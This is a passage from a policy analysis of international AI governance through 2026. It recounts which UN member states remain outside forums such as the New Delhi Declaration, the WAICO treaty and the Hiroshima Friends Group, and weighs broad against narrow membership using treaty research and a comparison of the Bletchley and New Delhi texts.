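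South Africa's exclusion from the G20 differed from missing an invitation to the Bletchley summit because G20 membership is supposed to be permanent. It showed that a host can keep out even an established member if the others do not stop it. South Africa signed the WAICO treaty eight months after Trump's announcement. The country has long had close relations with China and may well have joined anyway, but the dispute made another forum more attractive.

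### How much say over frontier developers

WAICO's members can influence frontier developers mainly by persuading China. Apart from China, the only members in the top 30 of the Global AI Index that Starr cites are Malaysia (24th), Brazil (25th) and Russia (29th), and none of the three has a leading frontier company. The Council could agree on a safety standard, but Chinese regulators would have to enforce it on Chinese companies, and American companies would have no duty to follow it.

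Decisions about releasing Chinese model weights are a good test of this influence. Shortly before the launch of WAICO, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model near the frontier that anyone can download and modify. Many developing countries value such models because they are cheap and because a foreign company cannot switch them off. But Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should be able to download the companies' model weights, according to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House. A restriction would directly affect most WAICO members. If Beijing consulted them before deciding, membership would be worth considerably more than the training places.

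Downloadable weights give governments some control without anyone's permission. A country with its own engineers can test such a model in local languages, add safeguards and keep using the version it trusts. That control depends on the developer choosing to publish the weights, and India and Pakistan get it equally. Using it is also expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so even at half a byte each it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory to run.

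Joint safety testing may be the most realistic way for WAICO's members to gain influence. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. A WAICO working group could test those models in Kiswahili, Urdu and Portuguese and ask the developers to fix any problems it found. Chinese companies that want customers in Kenya, Pakistan and Brazil would have a commercial reason to do so.

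The African Union and ASEAN have no frontier developers to regulate, but they have large markets, with nearly 700 million people in ASEAN countries and more than 1.5 billion in Africa. If their governments agreed to buy only models that had passed a common safety test, developers in the United States and China would have to take that test into account, much as they do EU rules. None of the regional texts creates such a rule, and members would find it hard to keep to one while competing with each other for AI investment.

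## Counting again at the end of 2026

The Advisory Body's count quickly went out of date, as the body expected. Adding four later lists to the original seven lowers the number of countries that appear on none of them from 118 to 71. The new number is calculated from the published lists and is not an official UN figure. Filling a few gaps in those lists could lower it further.

The recount uses the Advisory Body's rule, which treats a country as included if its own government has signed or endorsed at least one non-UN text that spans more than one region. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union does not count. The recount adds the New Delhi Declaration, the Paris statement, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and the WAICO treaty.

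The two summit declarations fit the rule exactly, but the Friends and WAICO need some judgement. *Economic Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the Friends as countries and regions that "endorse the spirit" of the process, which is vaguer than endorsing a text. For WAICO, a signature is enough, because it expresses support even if the country never ratifies the treaty.

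### Adding the four lists

The New Delhi Declaration added 29 newcomers, leaving 89 countries still excluded. The AI Impact Summit's published list includes 28 of the newcomers, and IANS reported that Guatemala, the 29th, joined a few days later.

- African: Botswana, Ethiopia, Gambia, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Seychelles, Tanzania
- Asia-Pacific: Bangladesh, Bhutan, Cambodia, Fiji, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Oman, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan
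- Latin American and Caribbean: Bolivia, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago

Five of the 118 countries signed the Paris statement. Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Morocco were already counted as included through New Delhi, so Paris adds only Djibouti and Thailand, leaving 87 countries excluded.

**Friends Group: four newcomers, 83 left.** The October 2025 list from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications adds Brunei, Laos, Malaysia and Vietnam.

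Of the 118 countries, 28 signed the WAICO treaty, and 16 of those are already inside by this point. The other 12 are Algeria, Belarus, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Dominica, Lesotho, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Sudan, Togo, Venezuela and Zambia. Counting them as inside leaves 71 countries outside.

By region, the result looks like this:

| Regional group | Member states | Outside in 2024 | Outside at the end of 2026 |
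|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 | 32 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 24 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 15 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **193** | **118** | **71** |

The number of African countries included rose by 16, but Africa still has the highest share of states outside the forums, at nearly three in five. The share is a little under half in the Asia-Pacific and Latin American groups.

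These are the 71 countries on none of the 11 lists:

- **African (32):** Angola, Benin, Burkina Faso, Burundi, Cabo Verde, Central African Republic, Chad, Comoros, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Eswatini, Gabon, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Libya, Madagascar, Malawi, Mali, Mauritania, Namibia, Niger, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Tunisia, Uganda, Zimbabwe
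- **Asia-Pacific (24):** Afghanistan, Bahrain, Iraq, Jordan, Kiribati, Kuwait, Lebanon, Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Mongolia, Nauru, North Korea, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Qatar, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Syria, Timor-Leste, Tonga, Turkmenistan, Tuvalu, Vanuatu, Yemen
- **Latin American and Caribbean (15):** Antigua and Barbuda, Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Grenada, Haiti, Honduras, Jamaica, Panama, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines

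Twenty-one of these countries have fewer than a million people each, and their governments would struggle to follow 11 initiatives even if they were invited to all of them. Several others, including Libya and South Sudan, have had years of war or political collapse. But neither size nor conflict explains the exclusion of Ghana, Uganda, Jordan or Ecuador.

### How firm the figure of 71 is

The number of excluded countries can only fall as more texts are added, because each new list gives every country another chance to be included and no country is removed once it has been. Nigeria, for example, still counts as included although it did not endorse the New Delhi text. Some of the drop from 118 to 71 might therefore come just from using 11 texts instead of seven.

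Counting only the four new lists, without the original seven, leaves 78 countries outside: the 71 plus Andorra, Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and San Marino. The four new lists therefore include far more countries than the seven older ones did, so most of the improvement is real. These seven countries are the only ones whose place still depends on having helped to draft the Council of Europe's treaty, down from 16 in 2024.

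The order in which the lists go in does not change the total, but it does change which one gets the credit. Taking out one list at a time is fairer:

| List removed | Countries outside |
|---|---|
| None | 71 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 87 |
| WAICO treaty | 83 |
| Paris statement | 72 |
| Friends Group | 71 |

Including the Friends Group does not change the count, because Brunei, Laos, Malaysia and Vietnam later signed the WAICO treaty too. India and China did the most to bring in new countries, largely separately. Only 12 of the 118 countries are on both the New Delhi and WAICO lists.

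#### Missing names

Three of the lists are incomplete. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives the Friends Group 66 members, eight more than the October list. Two of the eight, Peru and Switzerland, were already inside. Kazakhstan, also inside, may be a third, since its government's *Japan's Minister of Communications Welcomes Kazakhstan's Participation in the Hiroshima AI Process* mentions its part in the group's activities. So the unnamed members could add at most six countries.

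WAICO's 38th founding member is also unnamed. Paris may have had up to four late signatures. Côte d'Ivoire is the most likely, because it appears to be on some versions of the Paris list but not others. If every missing name belonged to a country now outside, the total would fall to 60. The true total is probably closer to 71, because most governments that join a forum are already in several others.

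#### Other lists that could count

Including some other recent texts would not change the count. For example, all BRICS members and all G20 countries are already inside.

Including Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI and supply chains, would lower the total from 71 to 68, because three of the members Starr lists (El Salvador, Panama and Qatar) are among the 71. It seems better to leave it out, since its main subject is the security of chip supplies, not AI rules. But WAICO is also partly about matching countries with AI suppliers, so someone could reasonably include both or neither. Including neither brings the total to 83.

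How the African Union is counted matters much more. Its Commission signed the Paris statement. If that signature counted for all 54 African states, only 39 countries would be left outside, none of them African, but the Advisory Body's rule forbids counting it that way.

### How many people live in the countries outside

The 118 countries made up 61 per cent of the UN's members but about 29 per cent of the world's population. China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria were never among them, and those five have about 44 per cent of the world's people.

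The shares below use rounded UN population estimates for 2024 throughout, so the changes come from governments joining, not from population growth.

| After adding | Countries outside | People in them | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original seven initiatives | 118 | 2.35 billion | 29% |
| New Delhi Declaration | 89 | 1.54 billion | 19% |
| Paris statement | 87 | 1.47 billion | 18% |
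| Friends Group | 83 | 1.32 billion | 16% |
| WAICO treaty | 71 | 0.86 billion | 11% |

Exclusion has fallen by more than 60 per cent by population, compared with 40 per cent by number of countries, because the larger countries joined first. Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Iran account for about half the people the New Delhi text brought in, and Pakistan accounts for more than half of those WAICO added.

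About two thirds of the people still excluded live in Africa. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is the largest excluded country, with roughly 109 million people, more than twice as many as Uganda, the next largest. If it endorsed a single text, the excluded share of world population would fall by more than a percentage point. The 21 smallest excluded countries have about five million people between them, so the share would barely change if all of them joined.

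Counting countries suits questions about whether states are treated equally, since Tuvalu and India each have one vote in the General Assembly. Population is more useful for asking how many people have a government with some connection to these forums, though using it means assuming that whoever governs a country represents everyone in it.

### Counting only texts about advanced AI

Little can be inferred about frontier AI from the figure of 71, because most of the new endorsements are for texts on other subjects. The New Delhi Declaration never mentions frontier or advanced models. Its passage on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks. WAICO's founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation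 Organization* (2026), but that aim covers AI in general. The Paris statement commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the commitments made there, but is mostly about access, jobs and energy.

Only the Friends Group clearly belongs in a narrower count. The code of conduct it supports is addressed to developers of advanced AI, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists security controls, safety research and monitoring for vulnerabilities after release among its 11 actions. Adding the group's October 2025 members to the Bletchley, Seoul and G7 lists gives this result:

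| Regional group | Outside in 2024 | Outside with the Friends Group |
|---|---|---|
| African | 51 | 50 |
| Asia-Pacific | 45 | 38 |
| Eastern European | 22 | 10 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 30 | 27 |
| Western European and Others | 15 | 4 |
| **Total** | **163** | **129** |

The share of the world's population living in countries outside these forums falls from about 37 per cent to just under 30 per cent. Two thirds of the UN's members are still outside, and Egypt is the only African newcomer.

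Even this overstates the progress. The Friends Group adds 34 countries, but 21 of them are EU members, which the EU's delegation had already represented at Bletchley and Seoul. And 29 of the 34 were founding members of the group in May 2024, four months before the Advisory Body reported. Only Brunei, Cambodia, Egypt, Malaysia and Vietnam joined later. If the experts had counted the group when they reported, they would have found at most 134 countries outside on this narrower test.

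The unnamed members could lower the 129 by at most seven, to 122, and Peru is a certain addition. A more generous count would include the Paris statement because of its lines about safety, which would bring in eight more countries: Armenia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Monaco, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and Uruguay. By any of these counts, more than 110 governments have still not endorsed an international text mainly about the most capable models.

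### Including the United Nations

At the other extreme, no country is excluded if the count covers only those with no right to enter any forum. Every UN member sits in the General Assembly and may attend the Global Dialogue, so all 193 have had a forum they can enter by right since 2025.

The number of countries outside is zero only if a right to attend counts as participation. If participation means attending, about 30 were outside, since 163 sent delegations to Geneva in July 2026. Counting only formal supporters would leave 76 outside, since 117 countries voted in February to appoint the Panel's members. Those 76 include Ukraine and the United States, which has the most frontier developers, so this count measures agreement with the UN rather than access to it.

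### Endorsement without influence

A country can be counted as included without having influenced the text it endorsed. Bangladesh and Guatemala endorsed the New Delhi Declaration after the summit had closed, when the text was already final. Bangladesh's endorsement alone added about 2 per cent of the world's population to the included total. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the summit as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments, so the text also contained little for a latecomer to have influenced.

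Most of the newcomers have only a slight connection to these forums. Of the 47 countries that have been included since 2024, 29 are on just one of the four new lists. Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan are each on ten of the 11. No country is on all 11, because none of the G7 has signed the WAICO treaty. These totals don't show who chose the subjects or wrote the drafts.

The count also misses the influence of some countries that are on none of the 11 lists, such as El Salvador and Saint Kitts and Nevis. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the first Global Dialogue and helped to write the summary. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people, will co-chair the second, where governments are supposed to agree on common priorities. As co-chair, it will have more formal control over that session's agenda than most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

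## Whether wider participation makes governance better or weaker

Many more countries take part in AI governance forums now than in 2024, but people disagree about whether this makes the rules better. Supporters of wide membership say it makes rules fairer, more effective and better informed. Supporters of small groups say that few countries host frontier developers, that small groups agree faster and on more issues, and that universal bodies adopt only what no member objects to.

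### Fairness, effectiveness and knowledge

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the argument from fairness to the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2026, saying that a technology affecting every state "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Barbados is one of the 71 countries still outside frontier AI governance forums. The governments at Bletchley had already accepted part of this argument in 2023, when they called many AI risks "inherently international in nature".

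The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it covers too much. American interest rates affect every state, but hardly anyone thinks every state should vote on them. Fairness is a better argument for including outsiders when a group restricts what they may do than when it publishes advice they can ignore. The safety institutes do not need Barbados's permission to publish a guide to testing models, but a group of governments that decided who may buy advanced chips or train large models would owe outsiders much more of a say.

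The effectiveness argument for wider participation is that rules fail if developers or misusers can go where the rules don't apply. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, warns that AI companies are likely to look for more permissive jurisdictions. He is a law professor in Singapore and was the UN Advisory Body's principal researcher when it drafted its report.

The need to cover most frontier model training is not yet a strong reason to include every country. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN's Scientific Panel. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, came into force in 1989 with 29 countries and the European Community. Together they accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of the main chemicals, according to *Is There a Broader-Deeper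 Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004). On these figures, an agreement between the United States and China alone could cover a larger share of frontier computing than the Montreal Protocol first covered of chemical consumption.

Controlling misuse may require wider participation. When a company publishes a model's weights, people in any country can run it, and the nearest police force may belong to a government that no forum has invited. Even an agreement led by very few countries would need help from others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put the United States and China in charge of making sure that "neither they nor anyone else" is advancing AI capabilities. That would be hard to verify without the cooperation of every country with large data centres.

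A selective group can also defeat its own purpose by leaving out a country it needs. Velasco and colleagues warn that if the summits relied heavily on the network of safety institutes, China might feel excluded and participate less. This is a good reason to include China, but it gives little reason to include a country like Barbados.

Supporters of wide membership also argue that outsiders notice risks that insiders miss. The safety institutes' tests in Kiswahili are a small example. Another comes from the General Assembly debate, where Jahangir and Hendrix report that the Democratic Republic of the Congo's prime minister and South Africa's foreign minister both connected AI to critical minerals, a subject missing from the Bletchley text. But the UN's 2024 survey found that Western and other experts ranked the harms of AI in nearly the same order, so outsiders may add detail more often than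 new categories of risk. A forum can also learn what outsiders know by consulting them without making them members, though members are harder to ignore because they can refuse to sign.

### The case for small groups

The fact that few countries host frontier developers supports a group of two or three countries, not the small groups that exist. The G7, for example, includes Italy and leaves out China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* applies the argument more consistently by proposing an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. The proposal favours few parties because a small group can respond quickly and change its rules.

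Others would start with a small group of allies rather than rivals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes two global institutions, modelled on the nuclear inspection agency and the non-proliferation treaty, alongside an American-led partnership of allies that would build frontier models. Countries might have to join an agreement on secure chips before they could join the partnership. Allies will find it easier to share technology, but a group of rivals can limit the race between its members.

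Chesterman also doubts that institutional design matters much by itself. Governments have power over AI companies through markets, infrastructure and the supply of key inputs, but may have little incentive to use it for a common purpose. If the US government does not want to restrain American developers, a forum of two countries will not restrain them any better than a forum of 193.

Small groups seem to be faster. In 2023, the G7 took about five months to get from its leaders' meeting in Hiroshima to a finished code of conduct. UN members took 22 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first session of the Global Dialogue, which produced no agreed text. The comparison slightly overstates the G7's advantage, since the UN had to create a new institution and the G7 already existed.

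According to the Center on International Cooperation, the central tension of any universal process is that the inclusivity that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it harder for governments to agree on anything substantial. The co-chairs' summary of the first session is consistent with this, as its points are very general. But a small membership does not guarantee strong rules. The G7's code is voluntary, and nobody checks whether companies' reports are true. The most public disagreement at any of the summits, over the Paris statement, was between France and two of its closest allies.

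### What research on treaties has found

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether broad agreements have to be shallow. They call an agreement deep if it requires its members to change their behaviour a lot. The standard argument for starting with few members comes from a 1998 model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in which the members of an organisation vote on one policy for everyone.

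Gilligan explains the model with 11 countries that pollute a shared body of water. Suppose, hypothetically, that country 1 puts 1 tonne of waste into a lake each year, country 2 puts in 2 tonnes, and so on up to country 11. Each country wants the limit per country to equal its own present level, and under majority voting the middle country's preference wins. If all 11 vote, the limit is 6 tonnes. If only the five cleanest countries form a group, the limit is 3 tonnes, so the smaller agreement is stricter.

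The broad agreement has a looser limit, but it can still remove more waste from the lake. If no country pollutes more than before, the limit of 3 tonnes makes only countries 4 and 5 cut back, by 3 tonnes in total. The limit of 6 tonnes makes countries 7 to 11 cut back, by 15 tonnes in total, which is five times as much. This requires the five dirtiest countries to stay in the agreement after losing the vote, and sovereign states can refuse.

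Gilligan mainly argues that the trade-off comes from assuming one policy for everyone. In his model, countries bargain over a separate limit for each member, and any invited country can reject the deal. Adding a reluctant country therefore does not loosen the limits on the others, and a broader agreement can even be deeper. Real treaties often work like this. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set different emission levels for different countries.

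How well this applies to frontier AI depends on the risk. A limit on training could bind the United States and China and require nothing of Barbados, so letting Barbados in need not weaken it. But while pollution adds up, so that each country's cuts help whatever the others do, some AI risks depend on the weakest safeguard. If one stolen or uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe, strict rules in ten countries would not make up for lax rules in an eleventh. A common minimum standard for developers resembles the single policy in the older model, so the trade-off may well return there.

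Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the idea on more than 200 global environmental treaties. They split depth into parts and looked at how each affected the number of countries that ratified.

| Feature of the treaty | Effect the researchers expected | Effect they found |
|---|---|---|
| Specific obligations | Fewer countries join | Fewer countries join |
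| Monitoring and enforcement | Fewer countries join | No significant effect |
| Help for members, such as money or technology | More countries join | More countries join, by a substantial amount |
| A procedure for settling disputes | More countries join | More countries join |

Researchers who studied environmental treaties concluded that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract members. As the researchers acknowledge, the study covers only completed treaties, so it leaves out any that failed because the terms were too demanding. Environmental treaties are also an imperfect guide to governing AI, which governments see as a source of military and economic power.

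The effect of wider participation may also depend on whether an agreement is the first or a follow-up. Chacha and Nussipov's *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* argues that large groups have trouble reaching deep trade agreements the first time, because their preferences differ too much, but not in follow-up agreements. The AI summits went the other way, producing a broader and vaguer text in 2026 than in 2023. One reason may be that a follow-up trade deal builds on existing obligations, while each summit host writes a new text from scratch. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade rules, separates what members promise on paper from how far membership changes their behaviour. A vague AI declaration that led governments to test more models could be deeper in practice than a strict one they ignored, but nobody has a comparable measure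 of how AI declarations change behaviour.

The best evidence on AI institutions themselves comes from *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). It gives 15 bodies and texts one score for breadth of membership, from 0 to 1, and another for what they emphasise. Emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness raises the emphasis score, while emphasis on rights and safety lowers it. The paper describes the Chinese approach as accepting "normative thinness as the price of breadth".

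Their scores support this only in part. Across the 15 cases, those with broader membership tend to put less emphasis on rights and safety, with a correlation of about 0.5. Without WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it, the correlation falls to about 0.3. The BRICS statement and the African Union's strategy come from groups with small memberships but score almost as far towards development as WAICO does, while the UN's Dialogue and Panel, which are open to everyone, score exactly in the middle. Who the members are and who leads them seems to matter more than how many there are.

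### The Bletchley and New Delhi texts side by side

The summit declarations look like a clear case of wider participation producing weaker agreements. Between November 2023 and February 2026, the number of UN members endorsing the main text more than tripled, and nearly everything about frontier risk disappeared from it. The table compares the UK government's published text of the Bletchley Declaration with the AI Impact Summit's declaration from New Delhi.

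| Subject | Bletchley | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Models of special concern | The most capable general-purpose models, and some narrow ones | None |
| Worst outcome | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not | None given |
| Particular dangers | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | "Potential security aspects" |
| Better understanding of the dangers | "Especially urgent" | "Remains important" |
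| Role of developers | "A particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Governments' own work | Risk-based policies, testing tools, expertise in the public sector | Continued cooperation on shared aspirations |
| International science | A network for research on the safety of frontier AI | A network for using AI in scientific research |
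| Access for poorer countries | Governments welcome policies that could help | Governments take note of a voluntary charter on access |

The two lines on understanding the dangers are the closest match. Both start from "deepening our understanding", but one then covers risks and how to address them, while the other covers only security.

Word counts confirm this impression. Without the lists of countries, the Bletchley text is about a third longer, but that difference is far too small to explain the gaps:

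| Word or phrase | Bletchley | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 18 | 0 |
| Safety | 12 | 0 |
| Frontier | 8 | 0 |
| Affirm | 5 | 0 |
| Resolve | 4 | 0 |
| Take note | 0 | 6 |
| Voluntary | 0 | 10 |

In diplomatic language, to "resolve" is to state an intention to act, while to "take note" of something is to acknowledge it without approving or rejecting it. Neither creates a legal duty, but a journalist or an opposition politician can much more easily ask what a government did about something it resolved to do than about something it took note of.

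Developing countries did not get firm promises on their own priorities, so if they had traded frontier safety for access, they would have received very little for it. The New Delhi text contains far more about access, skills and affordable computing than the Bletchley one, but governments only "take note" of the access charter, and describe it as "voluntary and non-binding". An Indian newspaper commentary, The Tribune's *India's AI ambition faces structural limits*, made the same complaint about the declaration's general promise to share AI's benefits.

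### What changed the text

The summits' shift away from safety began before the membership grew. *AI summitry growth beats safety*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, traces it to the Seoul summit, where governments started to discuss how countries use AI across the economy. The ministers' statement there had almost the same endorsers as the Bletchley text. In Paris, the organisers replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name, and spending plans took up much of the programme. Most of the new endorsers in Paris were EU members, which do not have a reputation for wanting less regulation.

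The original members did not hold out for stronger wording either. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley text in November 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the main New Delhi text, which does not mention frontier risk. Those 26 could have issued a separate statement on frontier risk in New Delhi, as a smaller group of governments did on safety testing at Bletchley.

Universal bodies can also accept language about risk. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which warns that improper or malicious uses of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges". That wording is milder than "catastrophic", but none of the 193 member states asked for a vote on the resolution.

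The host's aims explain the change of subject better. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American AI policy institute IAPS, reports that India wanted the summit to move the global conversation towards "demonstrable impact". The declaration follows the seven themes India chose, from human capital to energy efficiency. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues had noticed that each meeting's main focus largely followed its host's national priorities.

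The companies' promises changed in the same way. In Seoul they promised to manage the risks of their most advanced models. The Global Government Forum reported that in New Delhi, one of their two "Frontier AI Impact Commitments" was to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. A new host with new priorities explains why OpenAI or Google would promise something different, but a longer list of countries does not.

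The American position probably explains the verbs. The United States sponsored the 2024 resolution but refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, and it voted against the UN's Scientific Panel in the same month that it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while opposing formal structures for global AI governance. It could accept a text with "voluntary" in each of its seven thematic sections. The declaration also leaves out the UN's Panel and Dialogue, as DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) noted with regret. American opposition explains this omission, and the presence of developing countries does not, because many of them had supported both bodies.

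Wide membership may still have mattered indirectly. CEPA argues that the declaration's breadth was "by design", since it sets no hard expectations on testing, disclosure or liability. A host that wants as many signatures as possible has a reason to keep the wording undemanding, even if the newcomers would have accepted stricter terms. Without the earlier drafts, nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of the wording India chose and how much Washington required. The Geneva summit in 2027 will be a useful comparison, because Switzerland has made safety one of its two priorities. If 90 governments endorse a text there that names frontier risks, the number of signatories will look much less important than who hosts.

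### Pacing and "gatekeeping" in autumn 2026

The argument about membership became more urgent in September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation describes leading researchers and executives disagreeing publicly at the time over whether to slow development of the most capable models. Supporters call a slowdown "pacing the frontier". An effective limit would leave some better off and others worse off, unlike a declaration that only takes note of issues.

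Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that Pakistan took calls for pacing seriously but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he feared that a few countries would set the pace while restrictions held the others back, turning a safety agenda into "a strategy of technological exclusion". He argued that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, "a handful of companies or capitals" should not decide how to manage them. He wanted universal forums under the UN and praised WAICO, which Pakistan had joined as a founding member.

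Whether he is right depends on who has to slow down. If a limit applied only to the most advanced developers, countries behind them would have time to catch up. If it restricted chips or large training runs everywhere, it could keep the current leaders ahead. Several proposals are closer to the second kind of limit. The agreement led by the United States and China would stop everyone from advancing AI capabilities, and those two governments would be in charge at first.

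Deciding when to end a slowdown raises the same problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China as one step towards agreeing on the conditions under which governments could relax their limits. It also suggests that frontier companies could turn their own tests for releasing a model into such conditions. Both ideas are sensible ways to reach a quick agreement between the countries that matter most, but Pakistan's government would have no say over when the restrictions ended, which is close to what Dar meant by gatekeeping.

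At the same Security Council meeting, the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Dunya News reported that President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax". UN Secretary-General António Guterres compared AI to climate change and said developing countries should have an equal voice on both.

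Finland and Norway offered the most specific answer. Two days before the meeting, they launched a call for the control of frontier models, in which they asked for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards a possible international institution. By the Norwegian government's count, 22 leaders supported it at the launch, about a quarter of the number of governments behind the New Delhi text. Research on environmental treaties would predict less support for a more specific request, but the comparison is unfair because the New Delhi list grew for months. The call would not resolve Dar's worry unless countries such as Pakistan also helped to write the standards.

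Developing countries also disagreed among themselves. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models, a right that would be hard to reconcile with a worldwide limit on training. Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance. Nigeria's vice president told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

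Bangladesh's prime minister mostly wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Congolese prime minister backed the UN Dialogue and a fund for building AI capacity. These speeches are not a representative sample, but they make it hard to predict how a universal forum would vote on pacing. Some new members would want stronger rules than the United States does, and others would want no rules.

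The two sides could conceivably strike a bargain in which the countries with frontier developers accept limits and inspections, and the others get access to safe models, training and a say over when the limits end. This would follow the two most relevant findings on treaties, that members can have different obligations and that help attracts countries that would otherwise stay away. Nobody has yet offered the money to fund this help, and the United States rejects the limits.

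### A small core with wide consultation

Some researchers hope to combine the speed of a small group with the legitimacy of a large one by having both groups. The most detailed proposal is the two-track summit from Velasco and colleagues. Track 1 would be the core group on advanced AI, while Track 2 would admit more countries and discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

| Decision | Who would take it |
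|---|---|
| Agenda on advanced AI | Track 1 countries |
| Choice of future hosts | Track 1 countries |
| Agenda on AI's wider benefits | The host |
| Invitations to Track 2 | The host, or a steering committee of Track 1 members |
| Main political declarations | Mostly Track 1, where the researchers would concentrate political effort |

The plan would make the summits more predictable and keep discussion of frontier risk from being crowded out, as it was in New Delhi. Its weakness is that countries outside the core would discuss the benefits of AI while the core dealt with its dangers. Those dangers cross borders, and the UN's survey showed that experts outside the Western group worry about them too. The plan also gives Track 2 no right to see or change a Track 1 text.

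Velasco and colleagues recognise the problem and want the summits to take account of views from the Global South and to meet regularly with the UN. They also criticise an earlier steering committee at the Global Partnership on AI because its outside members risked being mere tokens. Track 2 could have the same problem. Consultation would mean more if the core published its drafts early, gave outsiders several weeks to comment and explained in writing which comments it had rejected. These steps would not give 193 countries a veto or delay the core by more than a few months.

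Small groups can also start a norm that others later adopt. Chesterman cites the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who sees a role for informal, like-minded groups in settling norms. Chesterman objects that this takes time, which the people affected by AI may not have. Others will probably take longer to adopt a core group's rules if they had no part in making them.

### When a newcomer changes a text

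Attendance at AI summits grew much faster than participants' influence. The New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and about 100 at Bletchley, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026), though the UK government put the Bletchley figure at about 150. DFRLab credits the Indian summit with turning the conversation away from a few elite capitals, but the declaration's wording does not show that the additional participants changed it. Including companies and campaigners alongside officials does not spread power very widely either. Natorski finds that governments keep control of the agenda and the negotiations even in forums that invite many others.

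There is no clear public case of a newly included country changing the wording of a text on frontier AI. This is only weak evidence that none ever did, because governments rarely publish drafts and a small delegation may have won a clause without public credit. The closest cases are countries that hosted a meeting, co-chaired one or proposed a text, rather than only signing. India, which had attended every earlier meeting, changed the summit's subject when it hosted. El Salvador helped write the summary of the first Global Dialogue as co-chair, and Kenya put AI's environmental effects on a UN agenda by tabling a resolution.

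The ozone treaty is a clearer example. China and India stayed out of the original agreement and joined only after its members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries replace the banned chemicals. Bernauer and colleagues cite this fund as an example of help that makes it easier for poorer countries to join. China and India were able to change the terms because the treaty would have failed if two countries that large had kept expanding their use of the chemicals.

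Few of the countries missing from AI forums have anything comparable to withhold. The Congolese and South African speakers may have been thinking of this when they mentioned minerals. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but batteries use far more of it than AI chips do, so a threat to withhold it would worry carmakers more than frontier developers.
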